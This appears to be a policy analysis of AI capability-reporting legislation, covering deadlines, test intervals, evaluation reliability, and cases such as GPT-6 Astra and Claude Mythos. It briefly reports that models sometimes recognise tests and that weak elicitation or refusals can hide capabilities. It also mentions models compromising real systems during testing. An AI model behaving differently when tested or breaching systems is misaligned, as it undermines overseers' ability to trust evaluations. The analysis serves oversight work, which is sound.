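On day 50 of the invented run, five days after the dangerous capability first appears, the company tests a saved copy of the model with no safeguards. Ten people with no training in chemistry use it to plan how to produce a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a nerve agent. Another ten attempt the same task with only a search engine. Chemists judge seven of the plans made with the model to be workable, compared with one from the other group.

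The testers see the scores on day 50 and finish their write-up on day 54, and the company's safety committee accepts the finding on day 60. The report is due on day 57, 61 or 67, depending on when the company came to "reasonably believe" the finding. US courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs, which favors an early date. But the company could say that on day 50 the testers had raw scores and had not yet drawn a conclusion.

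The report would have to describe the capability in detail and give the date of discovery, relevant context and any known implications for security or safety. The bill doesn't specifically require the scores, the test methods or the date when training will end, although Commerce could. Later supplements would have to cover the steps the company was taking to reduce the risk.

The company could dispute whether it owed a report by arguing that a written plan is not close to a weapon, because making the compound takes practical skill that the test didn't measure. The item's wording weakens this argument, since it covers capabilities that "could" materially enable weapons development, and the bill explicitly includes development as well as use. The item also requires help for people who otherwise wouldn't have the capability. A result of seven against one in the comparison with the search engine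 is strong evidence of such help, but seven against six would not be.

Pointing to safeguards wouldn't help the company much. The weapons item refers to capabilities, and the saved copy plainly has this one, even though the company might plan to release a version that refuses such requests.

An ambiguous result would be much harder to classify. If four plans made with the model had succeeded, compared with two made without it, the company might conclude that it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Several developers were in that position in 2025. They could have argued that this bill did not require a report, because failing to rule out a capability is different from believing the model has it. Commerce could use item G to make such results reportable, and probably should, since they are likely to be the most common kind of early evidence.

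### Two designs from 2024

Moran's bill resembles two earlier proposals, though both would have spread information more widely. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before the public hears. The finder of a dangerous capability could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. Finders send the evidence to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which sorts the reports and passes serious ones to defenders. Defenders could include agencies responsible for infrastructure or public health, other AI companies, or firms that make synthetic DNA.

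Reporting would be mandatory for developers of the most capable models and open to everyone else. The proposal recommends deadlines and cites existing ones in cybersecurity, such as the one-hour limit for US federal agencies to report an incident. It also suggests covering the projected capabilities of models that developers plan to train, which could give defenders information before there is a model to test.

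In one of its two scenarios, an improved open-source tool for designing biological molecules makes it meaningfully easier to design pathogens. Once such a tool is public, governments can't recall every copy by ordering its developer to do so. Reports would still let governments follow its progress and develop countermeasures.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a broader exchange of information. Developers would report current and upcoming training runs, including their compute and training techniques, only to government. They would share evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results, incidents and safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues left open whether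 reports should be due on set dates or when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Companies have since adopted parts of these ideas voluntarily. As of July 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its baseline safety level, according to the Future of Life Institute's survey *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" with one another. The survey's November 2025 edition found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

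Much of the later work on mandatory reporting concerns events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as harms and near misses, and the regime proposed in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would apply only after deployment. The federal channels that Hoefer describes also accept reports of control incidents and near misses.

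Moran's bill would bring back the central government recipient and add a deadline and penalties. Commerce is a natural recipient, since two of the offices that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* considered for the coordinator are there. But the bill has no equivalent of the assigned defenders. The Secretary may share a report with other agencies but doesn't have to, and no agency has to act on it. The bill also gives outside researchers no formal way to report, though they could find a capability the developer missed.

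### Secrecy, leaks and the volume of reports

Developers reasonably worry that a government office could leak their trade secrets, but an official can learn that a model helps novices plan a chemical weapon without learning how the company built it. Kolt and colleagues would keep technical details of training away from competitors, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would have the coordinator collect only what it needs to sort reports. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records laws and preserves trade secret protection.

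Leaks of hazardous detail are more worrying, because legal exemptions don't stop spies. A hostile government that obtained a collection of reports would learn which companies' models were worth stealing and what they could do. The best protection is to leave the dangerous material out. A report can give the success rate on a chemistry test without including any of the plans the model produced. Officials who need the full outputs could inspect them at the company or in a classified facility. Having no official channel is also risky, because a researcher with nobody to tell may publish the finding.

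A candid report is also valuable to anyone suing the company, as Hoefer notes, because it can show what engineers knew and when. Moran's bar on using reports in court would strongly protect companies against this, but it would also restrict state enforcement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over conduct that the company had partly disclosed to investigators. Under the bill, state lawyers would have to prove such a case with information they had obtained independently of any federal report.

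Other reporting systems have had problems with over-reporting. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites the CyberTipline, the US hub for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. One supporter of federal reporting, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggests making reports mandatory for the most serious events and voluntary for near misses. Another House bill would go further and make the whole system voluntary. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes it as a program at NIST for collecting reports of AI flaws.

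Repetitive reports are a bigger problem for Commerce than the number of reports, which is unlikely to overwhelm it because few companies train frontier models. Several leading models in late 2026 could probably "materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks, and so could almost every frontier model after them. If each new model leads to a report that it is good at hacking, officials will learn about as much as they do from a compute notice. Commerce could avoid this by defining levels within each item and asking for a new report when a model reaches a higher level.

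### A duty to report without a duty to test

None of these repairs would help if a company doesn't test its models for dangerous capabilities. The bill requires developers to report what they know or reasonably believe, but it does not require them to run tests. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Two companies could carry out the invented run with identical results but face different obligations. If one tests for weapons capabilities on day 50, it must report by day 57, and it could owe $20 million if it reports ten days late, on day 67. If the other never runs the test, it has no belief to report and owes nothing. If a halt depended on the report, the government would stop the run of the company that tested while its competitor finished training an equally dangerous model.

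The Secretary could demand the second company's records and question its staff under oath, but would find no test result if the company never ran the test. US courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only when someone strongly suspected a fact and took active steps to avoid confirming it. That would be hard to prove against a company that spent its testing budget on other things.

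Most frontier developers already test for dangerous capabilities, under their own policies or the EU Code. Hacking ability also has commercial uses, which gives companies another reason to measure it. Moran's bill would produce useful reports from these tests in its first years. But companies chose many of these tests when a bad result had few legal consequences, and thorough testing would be much riskier for them if they had to report results that could lead to a halt.

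The bill lets the Secretary issue regulations "necessary to carry out" the Act, and Commerce might try to use this power to require testing. A developer could object that Congress asked only for reports, and a court might well agree, so it would be safer to put the testing requirement in the statute. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from July 2026, would at least add outside scrutiny through audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that Congress fund government evaluators so that officials could run tests themselves or oversee companies' tests.

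A testing duty would have to specify which capabilities to test for, when in training to test, and how hard testers must try to bring out the model's best performance. It should also require developers to report every result, as the 2023 executive order did. With tests due every 20 days, the company in the hypothetical training run would report negative results from days 20 and 40, then, by day 67, a positive result from day 60. Officials would learn that the model had the capability and had probably acquired it between days 40 and 60.

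## Whether an evaluation is reliable enough to trigger a legal duty

Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help a novice kill people with a nerve agent, so developers test something safer and infer the danger from the results. A testing duty would produce plenty of these results, but a law that attaches duties to a dangerous capability still depends on how reliable that inference is.

### From a score to a finding

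A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on how the developer describes the threat, which tasks stand in for it, how hard the testers try to bring out the model's ability, where they set the pass mark, and how experts weigh the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) covers all five for biological and chemical weapons.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the full definition, which compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

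OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack laboratory skills, especially those scientists learn through practice and rarely write down, so it gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work. The testers tried various prompts and software setups where relevant, and OpenAI treats the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The pass marks come from human experts. For the tacit knowledge test, the mark is the score someone would get by giving the most common expert answer to every question. For the other three, it is roughly the score that only a fifth of the experts beat.

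| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three tests if refusals count as correct and two if they don't. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

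The weakest part of this reasoning is the inference from test results to the threat. The threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, but the tests compare the model's own answers with those of experts. A model could outscore virologists on written questions and still be bad at coaching a beginner who can't describe what went wrong. The pass marks are also less reliable than they look. Only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so its pass mark depends on how the third or fourth best of them happened to score.

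A trial with real novices resembles the threat more closely, but such trials are expensive and therefore often small. In the invented trial on day 50, seven of ten novices produced workable plans with the model, and one of ten did without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. For the ambiguous result, in which four novices succeeded with the model and two without it, the chance is 31 percent. With 40 people in each group and the same success rates, that chance would fall below 5 percent, so a company can often resolve an ambiguous result by running a larger trial.

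### The verdict on Astra's hacking

OpenAI had more direct evidence about hacking, because testers can let a model attack real software in a laboratory. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

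OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realized that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. It broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours.

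Irregular, an outside security lab, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. That conclusion was reasonable, but the definition didn't require it. Two products are not obviously "many" systems, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have pointed to Irregular's results. If a halt depended on the same definition, the developer's lawyers would argue over what "many" and "hardened" mean.

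### Time, tools and attempts

The browser result depended on how long the test ran. Astra would have failed within a 24-hour limit, and within 30 hours it would have broken only a copy of the browser with some of its defenses missing. It needed at least 41 hours to break the real product.

The testers also gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the task. Irregular tested without public internet access. This may explain some of the difference in results, although the targets also differed.

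The way testers count successes can change whether a model reaches a capability threshold. On ten long hacking tasks, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. If the threshold were 75 percent, Astra would reach it on the first measure but not on the second. The share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, while the average success rate is more relevant when a first failure would raise an alarm.

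Too little testing effort makes a model look safer than it is, so negative results need particular scrutiny. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to build a novel chemical or biological weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of this threshold but criticizes the evidence. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated biology test had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic may also have used fewer than ten experts for its human-run tests, including only three on chemical weapons, and it disclosed no outside check of its conclusion.

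A legal duty to report negative results should also require companies to disclose the time, computing budget, tools and number of attempts the model was given. Otherwise a company could truthfully report that its model had failed a test after giving it very little chance to pass.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The score may be inflated, because the model could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in.

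OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's results, reports that Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, compared with 100 percent on the public version. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, since the public version gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the new results in terms of complete break-ins. But a regulator who saw only the 100 percent score would greatly overestimate how reliably Astra could attack unfamiliar flaws.

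OpenAI has retired two of its earlier hacking tests because they had become too easy for its models, and it is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench for similar reasons. If a law permanently tied the duty to notify to one of these four tests, the duty would soon apply to nearly every new frontier model.

Models also sometimes recognize tests, which makes good results weaker evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use.

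### Models tested with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal normally scores as a wrong answer. On the 60 tacit knowledge questions, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so it declined or only partly answered 16 questions. It needed 48 correct answers to pass, so it would have passed if it could have answered ten of those 16 correctly, but neither score shows whether it could. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. By that method Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also a pass. But the method assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered.

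Counting refusals as correct also means that training a model to refuse more often can raise its adjusted score, even though the model has learned no biology. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to this kind of safety training.

A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer without refusing. OpenAI did this for the biology tests tied to its Critical threshold, and the two versions scored similarly. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, with a pass mark of 0.60. On a test of predicting which cells certain coronaviruses can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, with a pass mark of 0.75. Both versions failed both tests, so refusals can't explain the failures.

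For hacking, safeguards make a much bigger difference to what an ordinary user sees. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help. The company's published benchmark results reflect the access it gives to approved defenders. Someone who tested only the public product could easily conclude that Astra was mediocre at hacking.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that governments need safety results from both before and after mitigations are applied, because either set alone can mislead. Its review of leading companies' disclosures found that the companies rarely tested both versions of a model. It recommends requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies.

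Evaluation results without safeguards matter more than results with them for a notice during training. The developer may not have added the safeguards yet, and a thief who copied the weights could probably train them away. Results with safeguards become important when an official has to decide whether the public can safely use the model.

### How often a positive result is right

Even a good test gives wrong answers, and how often a positive result is wrong depends partly on how many models have the capability in the first place. Suppose that 10 percent of tested models have it, that the test catches 80 percent of those, and that it wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

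- 100 have the capability, and the test catches 80 and misses 20
- 900 don't have it, and the test wrongly flags 45 and clears 855

The test flags 125 models, of which 80 have the capability, so a positive result is right 64 percent of the time. It clears 875 models, of which 20, or about 2 percent, have the capability.

The same test means something quite different in another group of models.

| Share of tested models with the capability | Chance that a positive result is right | Chance that a negative result is wrong |
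|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

If only models trained with a lot of compute are tested, a higher share of them probably have the dangerous capability, so a positive result is more likely to be correct. This is a good reason to use compute as a first filter, even though it is an imperfect measure of danger. But as dangerous capabilities become more common among frontier models, a negative result is more likely to be wrong, even if the test is as accurate as before.

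Repeated testing also creates false alarms. If a harmless model takes ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has about a 40 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10). A law under which any single alarm stopped training would halt many harmless runs and penalize the companies that tested most.

These error rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. To find out how often a test misses a dangerous capability, testers would need models whose capabilities they had already established another way.

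### Different standards of proof for a notice and a halt

A positive result that is right 64 percent of the time is reliable enough to justify telling a regulator, but not leaving 145,000 chips idle. More than a third of such halts would be mistakes, whereas a mistaken notice means that an official reads a report and perhaps asks for another test.

The law often requires stronger evidence for more serious actions. In the United States, a police officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but a prosecutor needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. An AI statute could similarly require a developer to notify the regulator when it has some credible evidence of a dangerous capability, and allow a halt only when the evidence is considerably stronger.

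Suppose a first positive result triggers a notice, and a second positive result from an independent test with the same error rates allows a halt. Of the 125 models that the first test flags, the second would confirm 64 of the 80 dangerous ones and wrongly confirm about two of the 45 harmless ones. About 97 percent of halts would be justified. But the government would halt only 64 of the 100 dangerous models. It would have notices about another 16, which officials could keep testing.

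The second test has to be independent for this to work. If both tests share a flaw, such as too short a time limit, then when one gives a wrong result for a model, the other probably will too. A government team that chose its own tasks and tools would provide a better check than the developer repeating its own test.

A regulator could also lower the test score that triggers a notice. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones. It would produce 275 notices per 1,000 models, about two-thirds of them mistaken, but would miss five dangerous models instead of 20. Officials could probably handle that many false alarms.

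OpenAI's handling of Astra followed roughly this pattern. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On that weaker finding alone, it paused some internal work and promised to work with government agencies on testing. It reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. (OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer, but because of the Hugging Face break-in and not because of these results.)

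If the law had required notice whenever a developer couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, OpenAI would have had to notify the government in early August. Requiring a firm finding first could have left the government uninformed until September. The "reasonably believes" standard in the AI Incident Reporting Act falls somewhere in between.

A duty to notify when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability needs some limit, because a developer that had run no tests couldn't rule out anything. A statute could require notice only when a specified test has produced positive evidence of the capability, such as a score within a set distance of the pass mark.

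### Whether capability thresholds are too vague to legislate

Critics can fairly object that nobody should face fines or a halt for crossing a threshold as vague as "meaningful" help to a "novice". Companies' own policies show the problem, because they would rate the same model differently. A model that made it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use a known chemical weapon would be Critical under Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI would rate it High and reserve Critical for more advanced abilities, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young.

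The baseline for comparison can be just as unclear. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, whereas the novices in the hypothetical trial had a current search engine. If the law compared a new model with everything now available, including other AI models, a developer could argue that its model added nothing because last year's models were equally dangerous. Legislators could avoid this by setting a fixed baseline date.

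Companies do apply these thresholds to real models, though. In September, GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, and OpenAI judged it below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November the company decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met that threshold but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. The threshold was specific enough for OpenAI to distinguish between two closely related models, but it is less clear whether a court could apply it against an unwilling company.

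Regulators could make the thresholds more definite by defining the tests. A statute would describe the capability in general terms, and a regulation would specify the tests, the pass marks, the minimum time and tools, and whether the model should have its safeguards on. The EU Code already requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, but lets each company choose the measure. Developers could train their models for a published test, and tests quickly become too easy for new models, so the regulator would need the power to replace tests at short notice and to keep some questions secret.

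A second option is to require developers to report their uncertainty instead of a yes or no. On a 60-question test, a model with a true success rate of 80 percent will usually score between 70 and 90 percent, so a pass mark of 80 implies more precision than the test has. Astra's refusals added an even wider range, from 63 to 90 percent. A developer could report that range and explain which end it thinks is more accurate. Officials could then ask for a test of a helpful-only version of the model before deciding.

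Regulators could also set several levels of concern. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single threshold near a finished weapon pushes companies toward finding that a model hasn't crossed it. A company needs evidence about nearly every step of making the weapon to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but one step that remains difficult or uncertain is enough to show that it hasn't. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons but added protections that no rule fixed in advance required.

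The post proposes intermediate levels based on things a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often a human has to correct it. In the invented trial, a regulator might require a notice if at least two more novices in ten succeed with the model than without it, and consider a halt only if the gap is at least five in a larger trial. The result of four successes with the model against two without it would then require a notice, even though luck could easily explain the difference.

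## When a regulator would learn of a capability that appears during training

Even a perfectly accurate test can detect a capability only once someone runs it. The testers then need time to interpret the result, the company can wait until its deadline to report it, and the regulator has to decide what to do. Training continues throughout unless the company chooses to stop it.

### The four parts of the delay

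The delay (D) between the day a capability first appears and the day a regulator orders a halt is the sum of four periods:

D = W + A + N + R

- W is the wait for the next evaluation
- A is the time it takes to run the evaluation and judge the result
- N is the time the company takes to notify the regulator, up to the legal deadline
- R is the time the regulator takes to decide

Unless a law sets a testing schedule, the company's own schedule determines W. If the company tests every 30 days and the capability is equally likely to appear on any day, the wait averages 15 days and can be as long as 30.

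A depends mostly on the kind of test, because automated tests are quick and trials with human participants are slow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes automated biology tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The human trials took longer, so Anthropic ran them on one earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that the released model was about as capable as that snapshot.

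The law sets the maximum for N, and R depends on the regulator's staff, its powers and whether it wants to repeat the test. The periods can overlap a little, because a regulator that followed the tests as they happened could start deciding before the formal notice arrived.

### The invented run with tests every 30 days

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the dangerous capability first appears on day 45. The company tests the model on days 30, 60 and 90. Judging the result, notifying the regulator and reaching a decision each take a week.

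| Step | Day | Days since the previous step | Training compute so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability first present | 45 | | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| Next test | 60 | 15 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Company confirms the finding | 67 | 7 | 3.35 × 10^26 |
| Notice arrives | 74 | 7 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| Regulator orders a halt | 81 | 7 | 4.05 × 10^26 |

During the 36-day delay, the company adds 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. That is over a third of the whole run. The order prevents only the last 19 days of training.

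The example above is a fairly lucky case. If a capability first appears on day 61, the next test is on day 90 and the order comes on day 111, 11 days after training ends. No capability that emerges in the last 40 days of the run can lead to an order before training ends. The order also comes too late if the test on day 60 misses the capability.

A regulator could try to act before the capability arrives by requiring notice when a model reaches a lower warning level. Even if the test on day 30 showed that the model had passed that level, the order would come on day 51, six days too late. For the order to come in time, the company would have to test by day 24.

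Another approach is to build a margin into the tests. Training compute grows by a factor of 1.8 between day 45 and day 81, so a test that could rule out the capability for a model with 1.8 times as much compute would cover the delay. Anthropic's early safety policy called for a sixfold margin, which would have been more than enough. But Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It relied on rough forecasts instead.

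### Whether to shorten the test interval or the deadline

The day 45 example doesn't reliably show which part of the delay matters most, because the result depends so much on where the test dates fall. A company that tested every 20 days would also test on day 60, so the delay would still be 36 days. The table therefore gives averages over all possible dates, which are more informative, with the longest possible delay in brackets. It still allows a week each for judging the result and for the regulator's decision.

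| Time between tests | 3-day notice deadline | 7-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 22 days (27) | 26 days (31) | 34 days (39) |
| 30 days | 32 days (47) | 36 days (51) | 44 days (59) |
| 60 days | 47 days (77) | 51 days (81) | 59 days (89) |
| 90 days | 62 days (107) | 66 days (111) | 74 days (119) |

The three deadlines are the ones in New York's incident rule, the AI Incident Reporting Act and California's incident rule.

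Testing more often can shorten the delay more than tightening the deadline. A day off the test interval saves only half a day on average, compared with a full day for the deadline, but there is much more to cut from the interval. Cutting the deadline from seven days to three saves four days. Testing every 10 days instead of every 30 saves ten days on average and 20 in the worst case, and it gives the company another chance to detect a missed capability much sooner. The deadline becomes the larger part of the delay only when the company already tests every couple of weeks or more often. A legislature that debated whether the deadline should be 72 hours or seven days but left the test schedule to the companies would be addressing the smaller source of delay.

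If each round of testing takes a week to run and judge, a team that tests every ten days will have only three days between rounds. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A sensible compromise would be to run quick automated tests every ten days and slower human trials only after a worrying score.

A law could also require the company to pause training as soon as it confirms a finding, and to wait for the regulator's decision. Training would then stop on day 67 instead of day 81. If the regulator decided that the finding was harmless, the company would have needlessly left 145,000 chips idle for two weeks, so the law would work best if it gave the regulator a short deadline.

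### The same run under current rules

The EU compute notice is due by day 16 at the latest, at least 29 days before the capability appears. Most of the documents that do describe capabilities arrive after training has ended.

| Notice | When it arrives | Before training ends on day 100? | What it reveals about the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute notice | Day 16 at the latest | Yes | Nothing |
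| EU Code framework update | No fixed day | Possibly | A revised forecast at most |
| Incident report | Only after a reportable incident | Possibly | Whatever the incident showed |
| California transparency report | Day 160 | No | A summary of results |
| EU Code Model Report | Day 160, or about day 181 with an extension | No | Full results |
| California internal-use summary | As late as day 200 | No | A summary of any assessment |
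| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill), with tests every 30 days | Day 74 | Yes | A description of the capability |

The day 200 figure assumes that internal use starts on day 110, just after the company has sent one of its three-monthly summaries. By day 200, the public would have had the model for 40 days. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a better schedule, in which the developer writes a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally. In this run, the report would come on about day 110, still ten days after training ends.

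Internal use can also begin before training ends, which makes the California summary more likely to reach the regulator during training. If engineers start using an early version on day 70 and the summary dates fall at random, there is about a one in three chance that one falls in the remaining 30 days of training.

An incident can happen before release, but a regulator can't rely on one to reveal a capability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incident happened during pre-deployment testing and that an internal research model was among those involved.

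Some proposals have the same gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to disclose detailed information about a system to the Department of Energy before deploying it. In the invented run, the department might hear nothing until day 160. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. Without that disclosure, it argues, the government can't be confident that it knows what companies have built.

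### How often developers test during training

Few companies promise a test interval short enough to help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes what they had published by December 2025:

- Microsoft runs an initial assessment during pre-training, after it and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months.
- Amazon tests "on an ongoing basis", including during training.
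- Google DeepMind may test when it completes a pre-training or post-training run.
- Meta runs its first evaluations on an early saved copy.
- OpenAI will choose a point during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.
- Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is no more specific about timing. It states that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. Some of these companies probably test much more often than their policies promise.

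With a three-month interval, the hypothetical run would be tested once, on about day 90. With a six-month interval, it might not be tested at all. Intervals based on multiples of compute have a less obvious weakness. Naver suggests compute as one indicator of capability. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. Suppose a company counts only training compute and runs its first test on day 2, at 10^25 FLOP.

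| Next test after compute grows | Test days during the run | Day the company tests a model with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 64 |
| 4 times | 2, 8, 32 | None during training |
| 6 times | 2, 12, 72 | 72 |

Tests scheduled at multiples of compute are frequent early in a run and rare later. Multiples make sense because models tend to improve with proportional increases in compute, so the first ten days of a run may change a model more than the last ten. But a company following the fourfold rule would run no tests in the last 68 days. A law meant to support a halt should also set a maximum number of days between tests.

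Companies reasonably object that short intervals between evaluations can make testing worse. A test that is on time but fails to bring out the capability would be of little use to a regulator. When Anthropic had a three-month interval, it completed one set of evaluations three days late, which it said had allowed better elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

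Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, instead sets deadlines for publishing analysis. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. The 30-day rule covers risks from misaligned models and from automated research, so a finding about nerve agents would not trigger it.

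### What governments learned about Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a company having a model with a dangerous capability before the public knew about it. Anthropic noticed early signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. It made an early version available for internal use on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7.

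Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, recognized the danger of Mythos soon after it became available for internal review. He tried it one February evening and was staggered by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

Anthropic also briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full offensive and defensive abilities before any external release, according to a company official cited in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The discussions included CISA and CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers as well, including government organizations, but its system card doesn't name them or date their work.

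The official gave no date for the briefings, and "external release" could refer to more than one date. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* points out that many of Anthropic's partner companies had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. If their access counts as external release, officials heard by some time in March, but if only the April launch counts, they could have heard just a few days before the public.

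On the day of the public announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met Wall Street leaders and urged them to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*.

Anthropic seems to have told the government far sooner than the law required. Under California's three-month schedule, a summary covering internal use from February 24 could have arrived as late as May 25, almost seven weeks after the public announcement. A less cooperative company could have waited until then.

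Anthropic's 30-day rule has another weakness noted in the forum post, which a statute could easily copy. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination. The July version still starts the 30 days at the same point. The rule therefore limits N in the formula but leaves A to the company, which can delay publication by taking longer to judge the test result. A better rule would start the 30 days when the test finishes, or limit the time for judging the result.

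### How long judging and deciding can take

A week is a guess for both A and R, and real cases fall well on either side of it.

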